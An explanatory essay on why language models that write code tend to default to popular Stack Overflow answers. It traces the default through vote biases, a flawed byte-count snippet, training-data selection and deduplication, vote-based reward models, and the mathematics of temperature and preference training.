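# Why language models favour popular answers when they write code

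## What makes an answer popular, and how a model learns to write code

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and programmers now use them to write a great deal of code. Most programming tasks have several working solutions. When a request does not specify which one to use, the solution the model produces is its default. A common complaint is that the default tends to be a popular answer, one that is prominent because many people voted for it, copied it or use it. A popular answer may not be the best-suited answer, which is the one that best meets the needs of the task, including needs the programmer never wrote down.

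Suppose a teacher with a small Java program for a first programming course asks a model for a function that makes byte counts readable, turning 123,456,789 into "123.5 MB". The teacher wants students to read and change the function in their third week, but doesn't say so in the request. One well-known solution uses logarithms and takes a few lines, and a model could well return it. It works, but a plain loop that tries gigabytes, then megabytes, then kilobytes would serve the students better.

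### Stack Overflow, and three ways to be popular

The logarithmic function is a real one from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* that the site has more than 24 million questions, 36 million answers and 91 million comments, and that its content has been a major source of training text for language models. Someone posts a question, anyone may answer, and readers vote the answers up or down. An answer's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted, and readers can comment on any answer, often to point out a mistake.

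For years Stack Overflow put the accepted answer at the top of the page whatever its score. In September 2021 it began sorting answers by score by default. The change made little difference for a large part of the site, because many askers never accept an answer. In *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites*, Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2019) counted about seven million questions without an accepted answer, roughly half of the total at the time, although about 4.7 million of them had answers.

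Code can become prominent through votes, copying or adoption. When developers copy a snippet into their own projects, the same lines appear in hundreds of files whose readers may never have seen the original page. Adoption applies more to tools than to snippets. A library with many users appears in the import lines, tutorials and configuration files of the projects that depend on it, whether or not anyone voted for it. Votes, copying and adoption often occur together, but not always, and each appears in a different form in a model's training data.

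### What a vote measures

Each vote for an answer comes from a reader with their own problem, so the score adds up the judgements of people working on thousands of different projects. The score is a reasonable guide to what helps the typical visitor, but it contains no information about the teacher's students.

An answer's score also depends on things other than its content, and the best known is timing. Users of the site call this the "fastest gun in the West" problem: the first answer collects votes that a later and better one does not. Ericson (2014), in *How big is the fastest gun in the west bias*, measured the effect from inside Stack Exchange, the company that runs the site. Ericson took all questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score, and subtracted the later answer's score from the earlier one's. The first answer led by 0.43 points on average when one to five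 minutes separated the two. The lead was 0.47 over all intervals and 0.35 on questions with a thousand views or fewer. Ericson concluded that a superior answer could usually make up half a vote, except on popular questions, but allowed that fast answerers may be better programmers, in which case the figures overstate the bias. The exception for popular questions matters because solutions become famous on heavily viewed pages.

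Part of the early lead comes from the layout of the page. Early answers gather votes, which move them to the top, where the next reader looks. Late answers tend to stay at the bottom even when they are good, as Calefato and colleagues point out. In August 2009 the Stack Exchange sites stopped listing answers with equal scores by age and began to shuffle them, which allowed a cleaner test of the effect of position. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. An earlier analysis of the same change had found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled all the data, even though the advantage of being listed first grows with the number of answers on the page. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), which covers five years of activity on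 250 Stack Exchange communities, similarly found that voters relied more on an answer's position and its share of the words when a page held more answers. The author's reputation, which the site prints beside each answer, may also influence votes, and *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) treats it as a separate bias.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, put several of these influences into one equation. When a reader votes on an answer, the probability that the vote is positive is

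P(up-vote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. q is the answer's quality, R is the share of positive votes it already has, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The fitted numbers λ, ν and β set how much earlier votes, length and position count. The position term is β/2 for the top answer and β/3 for the second, so moving an answer from second place to first adds β/6 regardless of its content.

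Liu and colleagues fitted the equation to real voting histories and then estimated how readers would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same position with the same earlier votes. The resulting ranking matched the sentiment of users' comments and ratings of answer quality better than the site's own ranking did. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated both the sentiment and the quality, so the result depends heavily on one model's judgement. Still, we would expect this result if vote scores reflect both quality and luck.

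Not all the evidence agrees. Figl and colleagues showed 91 people code snippets on a simulated Stack Overflow page and asked how helpful each one was. Comments inside the code made a significant difference to the ratings, but an answer's position and displayed score did not. The experiment was small, and participants rated snippets they were given, whereas a real visitor first decides which answers to read. Position may therefore mainly affect which answers people read, and have much less effect on how they judge code they have already read.

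### Old votes and unanswered corrections

A vote cast in 2010 still counts toward an answer's score today, even if the library the answer concerns has since changed substantially. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and collected 52,177 answers that readers had apparently flagged as obsolete. They checked a sample by hand and found that three in four were obsolete, usually because a language, library or framework had changed.

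For 58.4% of the answers, someone complained within 24 hours of posting, so more than half were probably obsolete from the start. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to which answers to distrust. Only 20.5% of the obsolete answers were ever updated. Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the set, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker accepted a different answer after the complaint. Because the method finds only answers that drew complaints, it cannot show how many others became obsolete without anyone complaining.

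Requests for correction in general do somewhat better. Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, read 1,221 comments on 384 answers by hand and classed about half as requests for a change, such as reports of a bug or an outdated call. Votes on the comments did not separate these requests from ordinary chat. Users dealt with 55.3% of the requests within a day, but 36.5% were still open after a year. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, draw on the 36.5% figure when they say that nobody acts on "around one-third" of feedback. They also describe a call, getToken(), that stayed in an answer for years after a comment had reported it as deprecated.

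*Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites earlier work in which only 4.6% of answers were edited after any comment. This is much worse than the previous figure, but the two don't conflict, because 4.6% is a share of answers rather than of requests, and many comments don't request anything. The correction is often in a comment in small type below the code, while the answer's score stays as high as before, and developers usually copy the code without the comment.

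### The function that formats byte counts

The teacher's logarithmic function shows how far this can go. Andreas Lundblad, the Java developer who wrote it, told the story in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (2019). In 2010 he came across a question about printing byte counts in readable form. It already had one answer, with a positive score, which looped through the units from the largest down. Lundblad noticed that the units are powers of 1000 (or of 1024, in the binary convention), so a logarithm gives the right unit directly.

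The function first checks whether the count is below 1000, and if so prints it in plain bytes. Otherwise it computes

e = ⌊ln(bytes) / ln(1000)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The result is 1 for kilobytes, 2 for megabytes and so on. The function then divides the count by 1000 to the power e, rounds to one decimal place and attaches the matching letter. Lundblad admitted that the code was not very readable and probably slower than other solutions, but it had no loops and almost no branching. By 2018 it had more than a thousand up-votes. The earlier answer had lost its lead, on just the kind of busy page where Ericson expected early answers to keep it.

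Meanwhile, developers had been copying the function into their own code. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) took the ten Java answers most often linked to from files on GitHub, a major host of public code. They wrote a search pattern for each snippet and ran it over the Java files in a large public GitHub data set. Lundblad's function appeared in 997 files, of which 448 were distinct, and 351 of those distinct files did not link to Stack Overflow. A copy also ended up in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, whose maintainers later removed it over a licence conflict.

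The title of Lundblad's article exaggerates slightly, however. The function ranked first in links to it but not in copies, so its prominence depends on the measure. Four of the other nine snippets had more matching files, and the one with the most, 2,662, converts an array of bytes to hexadecimal text.

The function also has a bug. Take an input of 999,999 bytes:

- ln(999,999) / ln(1000) is about 1.9999999, which rounds down to 1, so the function chooses kilobytes.
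- 999,999 / 1000 is 999.999, which to one decimal place is 1000.0.
- The function prints "1000.0 kB". The correct output is "1.0 MB".

The function makes this error for every count from 999,950 to 999,999, and also just below a gigabyte and each larger unit. A programmer who tests it on a few ordinary file sizes will almost certainly see no errors.

When Lundblad wrote the article, all 22 answers on the page had this bug or a variant of it, including those that relied on established libraries, so voters had no correct answer to choose. Votes and copying then spread the error. Once the code was in hundreds of files with no link back to the page, a correction on the page could not easily reach them. Lundblad's repaired version is longer and even harder to read, and Lundblad advised against using it in production.

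### How a model learns to write code

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Its basic operation is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and code and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum

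−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This sum depends only on how well the model predicts what people wrote, not on whether the code runs or suits anyone's project.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. For some tasks the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. For others it comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer.

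A trained model writes a reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. This is called sampling. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software pick the most likely tokens more often.

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and editing files and executing commands. A model that receives only the teacher's request can't know about the students, while an agent working in the course folder might open the lesson plan.

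### Three claims

People who complain that models recite Stack Overflow often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

1. Models favour popular answers. To test this, it is not enough to find a famous snippet in a model's output, since the famous solution is sometimes the right one. The test needs tasks where the popular answer and the best-suited answer differ, and it has to specify whether "popular" means votes, copies or users.

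2. The preference for popular answers makes generated code longer than it needs to be. This does not follow from the first claim. Lundblad's function was popular and very short, and making it correct made it longer. If models write too much code, the cause may lie elsewhere in their training.

3. Asking again repairs the result. A follow-up prompt, meaning a further message in the same conversation, can supply what the first request left out, and a teacher who mentions the students may well get the loop. A bare request for something better adds no such information. For the byte-count function it would also have to lead the model to a correct version that, until 2019, none of the 22 answers on the original page contained.

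## How votes and copies enter the training of a model

Popularity affects training even though the pretraining loss has no term for votes. Developers use votes to choose and arrange the training text, and copied code appears in that text many times. Some developers also train reward models directly on votes. A score printed beside an answer is only a few more characters for the model to predict, and developers may remove it before training.

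### Which answers a model reads, and in what order

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the training data for Meta's LLaMA models source by source. Meta's researchers took the 28 largest sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, removed the HTML tags and sorted the answers by score, highest first. This text made up 2% of the training mix, or about 28 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens, and the largest models trained on it roughly once.

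The order matters because the model predicts text from left to right. For a question q with three answers, the training sum contains

−log p(a₁ | q) − log p(a₂ | q, a₁) − log p(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂)

Only the first term trains the model to continue from a bare question, which is what it has to do when a programmer types a question and nothing else. In a sorted file a₁ is always the answer with the highest score, while in a shuffled file it would be that answer only a third of the time. Sorting therefore trains the model towards high-scoring answers, even though the model is never given a score. The model still learns the other answers, but as text that follows a more popular one. This effect follows from how pretraining works, but its size is unknown because Touvron and colleagues did not train a second model on shuffled answers. Post-training may also change it.

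The Pile, a training collection from the open-model research group EleutherAI, includes at most the top three answers to each Stack Exchange question, and only those with at least three up-votes (*The Pile*, 2021). The Stack Exchange part holds 15.6 million documents from 365 sites, mostly from Stack Overflow. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the Pile.

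Under this rule, at most three of the 22 answers on Lundblad's byte-count page could enter the Pile. A correct answer that arrived late and received two votes would be missing. So would any comment that reported the bug, because EleutherAI kept only the text of questions and answers. It also dropped the dates, so only the wording can show whether an answer was written in 2010 or ten years later. The missing answers are left out rather than marked as worse, and the same code may still appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

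Votes also shape the general web text in the Pile. EleutherAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and dropped links with a combined score below three. It then used the remaining pages as examples of good text to train a classifier, a program that estimated how closely other pages resembled them. EleutherAI used the classifier to help select pages from Common Crawl, a vast archive of the web, and kept about a quarter of them. Reddit votes therefore influenced the selection of pages that no Reddit user had voted on. Touvron and colleagues used a similar classifier, but their examples were pages that Wikipedia cites.

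### What deduplication removes and what it leaves

A text that appears a hundred times in the training data counts a hundred times in the training loss, so predicting it well reduces the loss more than if it appeared once. Developers try to limit this effect through deduplication, which removes repeated material before training. For code, they usually compare whole files, so they tend to miss copied snippets, which are seldom whole files.

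The simplest method removes exact copies. Touvron and colleagues applied it to their GitHub files. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the methods used for seven other code models, and five relied on exact matching, sometimes ignoring spaces or punctuation. Exact matching works well on unedited forks, which are copies of a whole project under another account, but it misses a copied file if even one variable has been renamed. Baltes and Diehl found the byte-count function in 997 Java files, and exact deduplication would still have left 448 of them.

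Near-deduplication also catches files that differ slightly. It breaks each file into short runs of tokens and compares the two resulting sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of token runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. It is 1 for files with the same runs and 0 for files with none in common. Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so developers use MinHash, which gives each file a short fingerprint that is likely to match those of similar files. Ben Allal and colleagues used runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16 to 20% of files compared with an earlier setting.

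A popular snippet can pass such a filter. Suppose two programs of 400 lines share a 20-line function and nothing else. If we count lines instead of runs of tokens, they have 20 lines in common out of 780, a similarity of about 0.03, so the filter keeps both programs and both copies of the function. It also keeps a Python translation, a version with new variable names and a tutorial that explains the logarithm in prose, because these express the same idea in different text.

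File-level deduplication has almost no effect on the popularity a library gains from having many users. Thousands of unrelated programs may import the same library, and a shared import does not make their files duplicates.

EleutherAI lacked the memory to deduplicate the whole Pile, so it removed duplicates only within two sets of web pages, where they made up 26 to 28% of documents. An answer in the Pile's Stack Exchange data could therefore remain alongside whole copies of it in the GitHub data.

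### Selecting code by stars

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as a kind of public vote. EleutherAI treated stars as a sign of quality and took code only from projects with more than 100. In the survey behind *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% of participants said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, so stars help to attract new users as well as reflecting existing ones.

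Ben Allal and colleagues at the open research project BigCode tested whether stars are a useful way to choose training data. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript code. They trained another on only the files from projects with at least five stars, about 83 GB.

The model trained on starred projects did worse. Each model tried every problem in two standard sets of short programming problems 100 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The star filter lowered the share of solved problems by 3 to 6 percentage points across the three languages. In another test, where the models had to restore a missing line of code exactly, the success rate fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

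The second model had far less data, which could explain why it did worse. Ben Allal and colleagues reply that it fell behind early in training, which suggests that the quality of the data also mattered. This is reasonable, but a model trained on an equally small random sample would have been a better test. Starred projects may also be less varied, which would hurt most in a test with 100 attempts, where a model benefits from trying different approaches.

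By contrast, stricter near-deduplication raised the share of solved problems by 1 to 4 points. The team used it for its final model and left out the star filter. The experiment is evidence against stars as a measure of quality, at least for small models of that period. It did not measure whether a model trained on starred projects chooses popular solutions more often.

### Votes as a reward

Votes affect a model's pretraining data, and they can also enter post-training through the reward model. Training a reward model takes many human comparisons, which are expensive, while forums hold millions of votes that anyone can download. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained reward models on forum data before training them on smaller sets of comparisons closer to the intended task.

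They gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

s = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)) + 1 if the asker accepted it

An answer whose vote total was negative got −1 instead. Take three invented answers to the teacher's question about byte counts:

- The logarithmic function has 1,023 up-votes and the asker did not accept it. Since log₂(1,024) = 10, it scores 10.
- The plain loop has 6 up-votes and the asker accepted it. log₂(7) is about 2.8, which rounds to 3, and acceptance brings the score to 4.
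- An answer that confuses bits with bytes has a vote total of −2, so it scores −1.

Askell and colleagues then drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They prepared 5.8 million such training pairs from Stack Exchange. In our example, the logarithmic function gets the "better" label, although the loop suits the teacher's students more. The label records only which answer scored higher, so a score of 10 against 4 counts the same as 4 against 3.

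The logarithm and the rounding mainly produce ties. Answers with 1,000 and 1,023 up-votes both score 10, so they cannot form a pair. Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes. That weight is generous, because Zhang and colleagues found no asker who switched to another answer after a complaint that the accepted one was obsolete.

Training on forum data helped most when few other comparisons were available, and it helped larger models more. Askell and colleagues found that simple labels of "good" and "bad" transferred better than the full ranking, and they suspected that a model trained on the ranking had to unlearn part of it later. They also had to train the reward model to predict the text of the higher-scoring answer. Without this, it often did worse than a model with no forum training, perhaps because it picked up superficial features such as length.

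Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried the same idea on a larger scale. Most of them worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. An answer's score was its up-votes minus its down-votes, plus one if it was accepted. For an answer with hundreds of votes, acceptance therefore counted for much less than under Askell and colleagues' rule.

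The reward model gives each answer a number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to model comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that answer w beats answer l:

P(w beats l) = σ(r_w − r_l)

σ is again the logistic function. The training loss is −log P for the answer that really had more votes. If the model rates that answer one point above its rival, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it rates it one point below, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training thus pushes the numbers apart in the direction the voters chose.

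This loss doesn't depend on the size of the lead either. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the gap in votes and found that pairs one or two votes apart were about as useful as pairs at least eleven votes apart. This is somewhat surprising, because luck can easily produce a small gap. Ericson estimated the advantage of answering first at close to half a vote.

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the better answer.

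| Test | Stack Exchange | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 62.8 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| Answers with a checkable result | 62.1 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| RMB, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench, a mixed test | 84.4 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench, a mixed test | 72.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 |

Stack Exchange ranked first on every test. Votes from its mathematics site alone worked nearly as well as votes from the whole network, so the model must have learned something more general than which answers are popular on a given topic. On tests with checkable answers, including coding tests, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving with more votes, but the smallest model did not improve on any of them.

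Early in training, the reward models relied too much on style. They picked the answer with more votes 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. The 57% figure rose as training went on. Larger models and longer training both reduced the influence of length and formatting, but the models still relied on them more than the voters had.

The Qwen team also trained two reward models on in-house comparisons, starting one of them from the vote-trained model. It then used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. Starting from the vote-trained model raised the score on the team's coding test from 56.6 to 64.5, the largest gain in any category. The mathematics score rose from 60.1 to 62.4 and the open question answering score from 70.3 to 71.4. A language model judges the answers in these tests, so the higher coding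 score doesn't necessarily mean that more programs worked.

Wang and colleagues add that developers now base much of the reward in mathematics and coding on automatic checks, so they rely less on reward models. But if the logarithm and the loop both pass a test, the result gives no basis for preferring one. If votes still influence code through the reward, we would expect to see it in such choices.

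### When votes make a poor reward

A reward model trained only on votes can also do worse than chance at predicting which answers people prefer. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues trained a small one, with about 220 million parameters, on votes from Stack Exchange (*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, 2023). They then had people compare answers that language models had written to difficult research questions. The reward model agreed with the majority of the judges only 38.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For example, people preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, but the reward model agreed with the judges in only 28% of those comparisons.

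It also gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. In a separate comparison, people preferred ChatGPT's answer to the top-voted human answer by 57% to 43%. Rosset and colleagues blame noise in the votes, differences in style between human and machine answers, and the lack of irrelevant answers in the training data.

To fix this, they added training pairs that each illustrate a principle. In some, an answer to the question ranks above an answer to a related question. In others, an answer written with access to evidence ranks above one written without it. Adding only the irrelevant answers did not help, and agreement was 34.2%. Agreement passed 50% only when the training pairs included answers from a language model, and it reached 66.8% with the full set.

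This seems to contradict the results from Qwen. Model size is a more likely explanation than the amount of data, since the smallest Qwen model did poorly on checkable answers. The amount of data is probably not the reason because Wang and colleagues already got good results from 800,000 pairs, while Rosset and colleagues drew on 905,000 posts. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Rosset and colleagues also tested an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Stack Exchange, and it ranked answers poorly when irrelevant ones were mixed in. The research questions also had no single right answer, and on subjective tests Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from more votes.

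Wang and colleagues also looked at pairs in which the votes contradicted an existing Qwen reward model. When they trained a new model only on the strongest disagreements, it chose the better answer in just 15.8% of RewardBench pairs. Training only on cases where the votes contradict a good reward model teaches the new model to do the opposite of the good one, whoever was right in each case, so the low score does not show that the voters were wrong. Wang and colleagues treated such disagreements as real preferences and kept them. Some probably are, but timing and position also affect votes, so it is unlikely that all of them are.

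### From outputs back to documents

Many developers do not publish their recipes in this much detail. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues observed that most existing models relied on private or undocumented data, with descriptions as short as "Books – 2TB". Ben Allal and colleagues attributed the secrecy around code models partly to the models' commercial value and partly to legal uncertainty about sharing training data. The published recipes date from 2021 to 2025 and do not show whether the developers of the leading models of 2026 still sort answers by score or reward popular ones, or how they use any text licensed from Stack Overflow.

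Another approach is to start from a model's output and look for the training documents that made it more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They had access to the pretraining data, which outsiders usually lack. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but this costs far too much. They used an estimate called an influence function:

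I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the output. ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. Together, H⁻¹ and ∇L estimate how θ would shift if document x had slightly more weight in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the output's probability. A positive result means the document made the output more likely.

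Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For the mathematical questions, Stack Exchange supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the data would predict. Other sources of code supplied about twice as many. Both were similarly over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely.

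This suggests that Stack Exchange can matter much more than its small share of the training data implies. But the questions were about arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and none required writing a program. The comparison was also between sources, so it can't show whether answers with many votes had more influence than those with few.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for the mathematical questions usually showed a method instead, such as a JavaScript function that calculates the slope of a line. Facts often appeared in several influential documents, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may have to appear repeatedly in training before a model memorises it.

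If the same holds for code, a model that answers the teacher with a logarithm may have learned the method from many pages that use it, rather than memorised Lundblad's function. Removing every copy of the function would leave those pages in place. The name of a library is more like a fact, so we would expect repetition to matter more for the choice of library.

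## How training and sampling turn a common answer into the default

Developers' choices about training text favour popular answers, and sampling and post-training can turn that advantage into a default that the model returns nearly every time. The training text alone doesn't explain such consistency. If half of the relevant pages used a logarithm, a model that copied the proportions in its data would still write something else half of the time.

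### What an incomplete request leaves open

The teacher's request for a byte-count function doesn't mention the students, so the model has to answer everyone who might type the same words. The probability of an answer a to a prompt q is a sum over the situations s that could lie behind the prompt:

P(a | q) = Σₛ P(s | q) × P(a | s, q)

Suppose nine in ten such requests come from working programmers and one in ten from teachers of beginners. The numbers in this table are invented.

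| Answer | Working programmer | Teacher of beginners | Situation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Plain loop | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Library call | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two. For the logarithm, it is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.50. The loop suits most teachers best, but teachers send few of the requests, so the logarithm leads. A prompt that mentions the students shifts the model's probabilities to those in the middle column. The formula describes the distribution the model learns and does not imply that the model works through a list of situations.

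Pretraining alone does not push the model to exaggerate the most common answer's lead. If the three answers occur with frequencies f and the model gives them probabilities p, the average loss is −Σ f log p, which is lowest when p equals f. Here the minimum is 1.03, while a model that gave the logarithm a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each would have a loss of 1.55. An ideal pretrained model would therefore write the loop three times out of ten.

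The frequencies in the training data are still a poor guide to what the teacher needs, because they come from people who published code, who may differ from the people now asking for it. Filtering the data by votes or stars shifts the frequencies further.

### Copies, likely answers and changed rules

A model is more likely to reproduce a text word for word if the text is repeated in its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested sequences that appeared between 2 and 900 times in the training data, in groups of 1,000, and measured how many a model would reproduce. The share grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models did reproduce some sequences with only a few copies, but rarely.

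The earlier paper *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models that had a given text in their training data with models that did not. By this measure, memorisation decreased as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39 among frequent texts. This is because removing one copy leaves the others in place. The result is compatible with the later finding that duplication increases memorisation, since hundreds of copies of the byte-count function can matter together even if no single copy matters much.

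Frequency can influence a model even when a task has only one correct answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this, and also predicted that the probability of the output would matter more than that of the input. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), it was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The cipher works the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how probable the answer is.

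*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied a similar idea to programming, using an invented language called ThonPy. It is identical to Python 3.7 except that lists, tuples and strings count from 1 instead of 0, so x[1] is the first item of a list rather than the second. A programmer who understands indexing can adjust, but a model that follows habits learned from millions of Python files will pick the wrong item. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 showed some abstract skill across the 11 tasks with changed rules, but often relied on narrow procedures that transferred poorly.

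Failure under changed rules can have other causes. For letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argued that models failed because they had trouble counting positions. ThonPy also depends on exact positions, so the same objection may apply there. It applies less to the cipher test, because both kinds of message need the same decoding.

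These results are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the percentages do not apply to the models of 2026. Experiments on newer models instead use tasks with many correct answers and count how many of those answers a model ever gives.

### Temperature

Temperature is the simplest way to enlarge a lead. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

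p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The logarithm, the most likely of the three answers, now appears about 66% of the time instead of 50%. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1.

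This calculation is exact only if a single token decides the answer. That is nearly true of an import line, where the token after "import" may determine which library the program uses. But most solutions depend on many tokens, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) both prove that this generally gives a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods agree exactly on the last token, because nothing comes after it.

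Applying temperature to each token rather than to whole programs can change which answer is more likely. Suppose the logarithmic version has probability 0.4 and is always written the same way, while the loop is written in three ways with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. For whole programs, this gives weights of 0.16 for the logarithm and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the loops, so the logarithm is chosen 57% of the time. But a model that works token by token first chooses between starting a logarithm (0.4) and starting a loop (0.6). Those weights become 0.16 and 0.36, so it chooses a loop 69% of the time. A low temperature applied to each token therefore favours the most common way to begin, which may not lead to the most common complete program.

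Raising the temperature only partly restores the other answers. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat models gave similar responses to open-ended requests even at high temperatures. They attributed some of this to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Much of the narrowing must therefore already be in the probabilities the model computes.

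### Why preference training favours familiar text

Developers call training against a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the one they started from. The training then maximises

E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref)

Here r(a) is the reward for answer a, and π(a) and p_ref(a) are the probabilities of a under the new model and the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p_ref(a)). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty.

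To find the best π, define

π*(a) = p_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and notes that π* gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. The penalty therefore keeps the model from collapsing completely onto one answer, although the probability of the others can become negligible.

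If the reward measured only quality, two equally good answers would keep their original ratio. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it also measures familiarity. They call the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text typicality bias, and relate it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. Since a pretrained model gives familiar text a high probability, they write the reward as

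r(a) = r_true(a) + α log p_ref(a)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels.) When this reward goes into the formula for π*, the bias becomes an extra factor of p_ref(a)^(α/β), which gives

π*(a) ∝ p_ref(a)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(a)/β)

When the answers are equally useful, this is the temperature formula with 1/T = 1 + α/β, applied to whole answers. If α equals β, the power is 2, and training changes the probabilities of our three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, before any change in temperature. If the software then samples at T = 0.5, and a single token determines the answer, the combined power is 4 and the probability of the logarithm, the most common answer, rises to 0.87.

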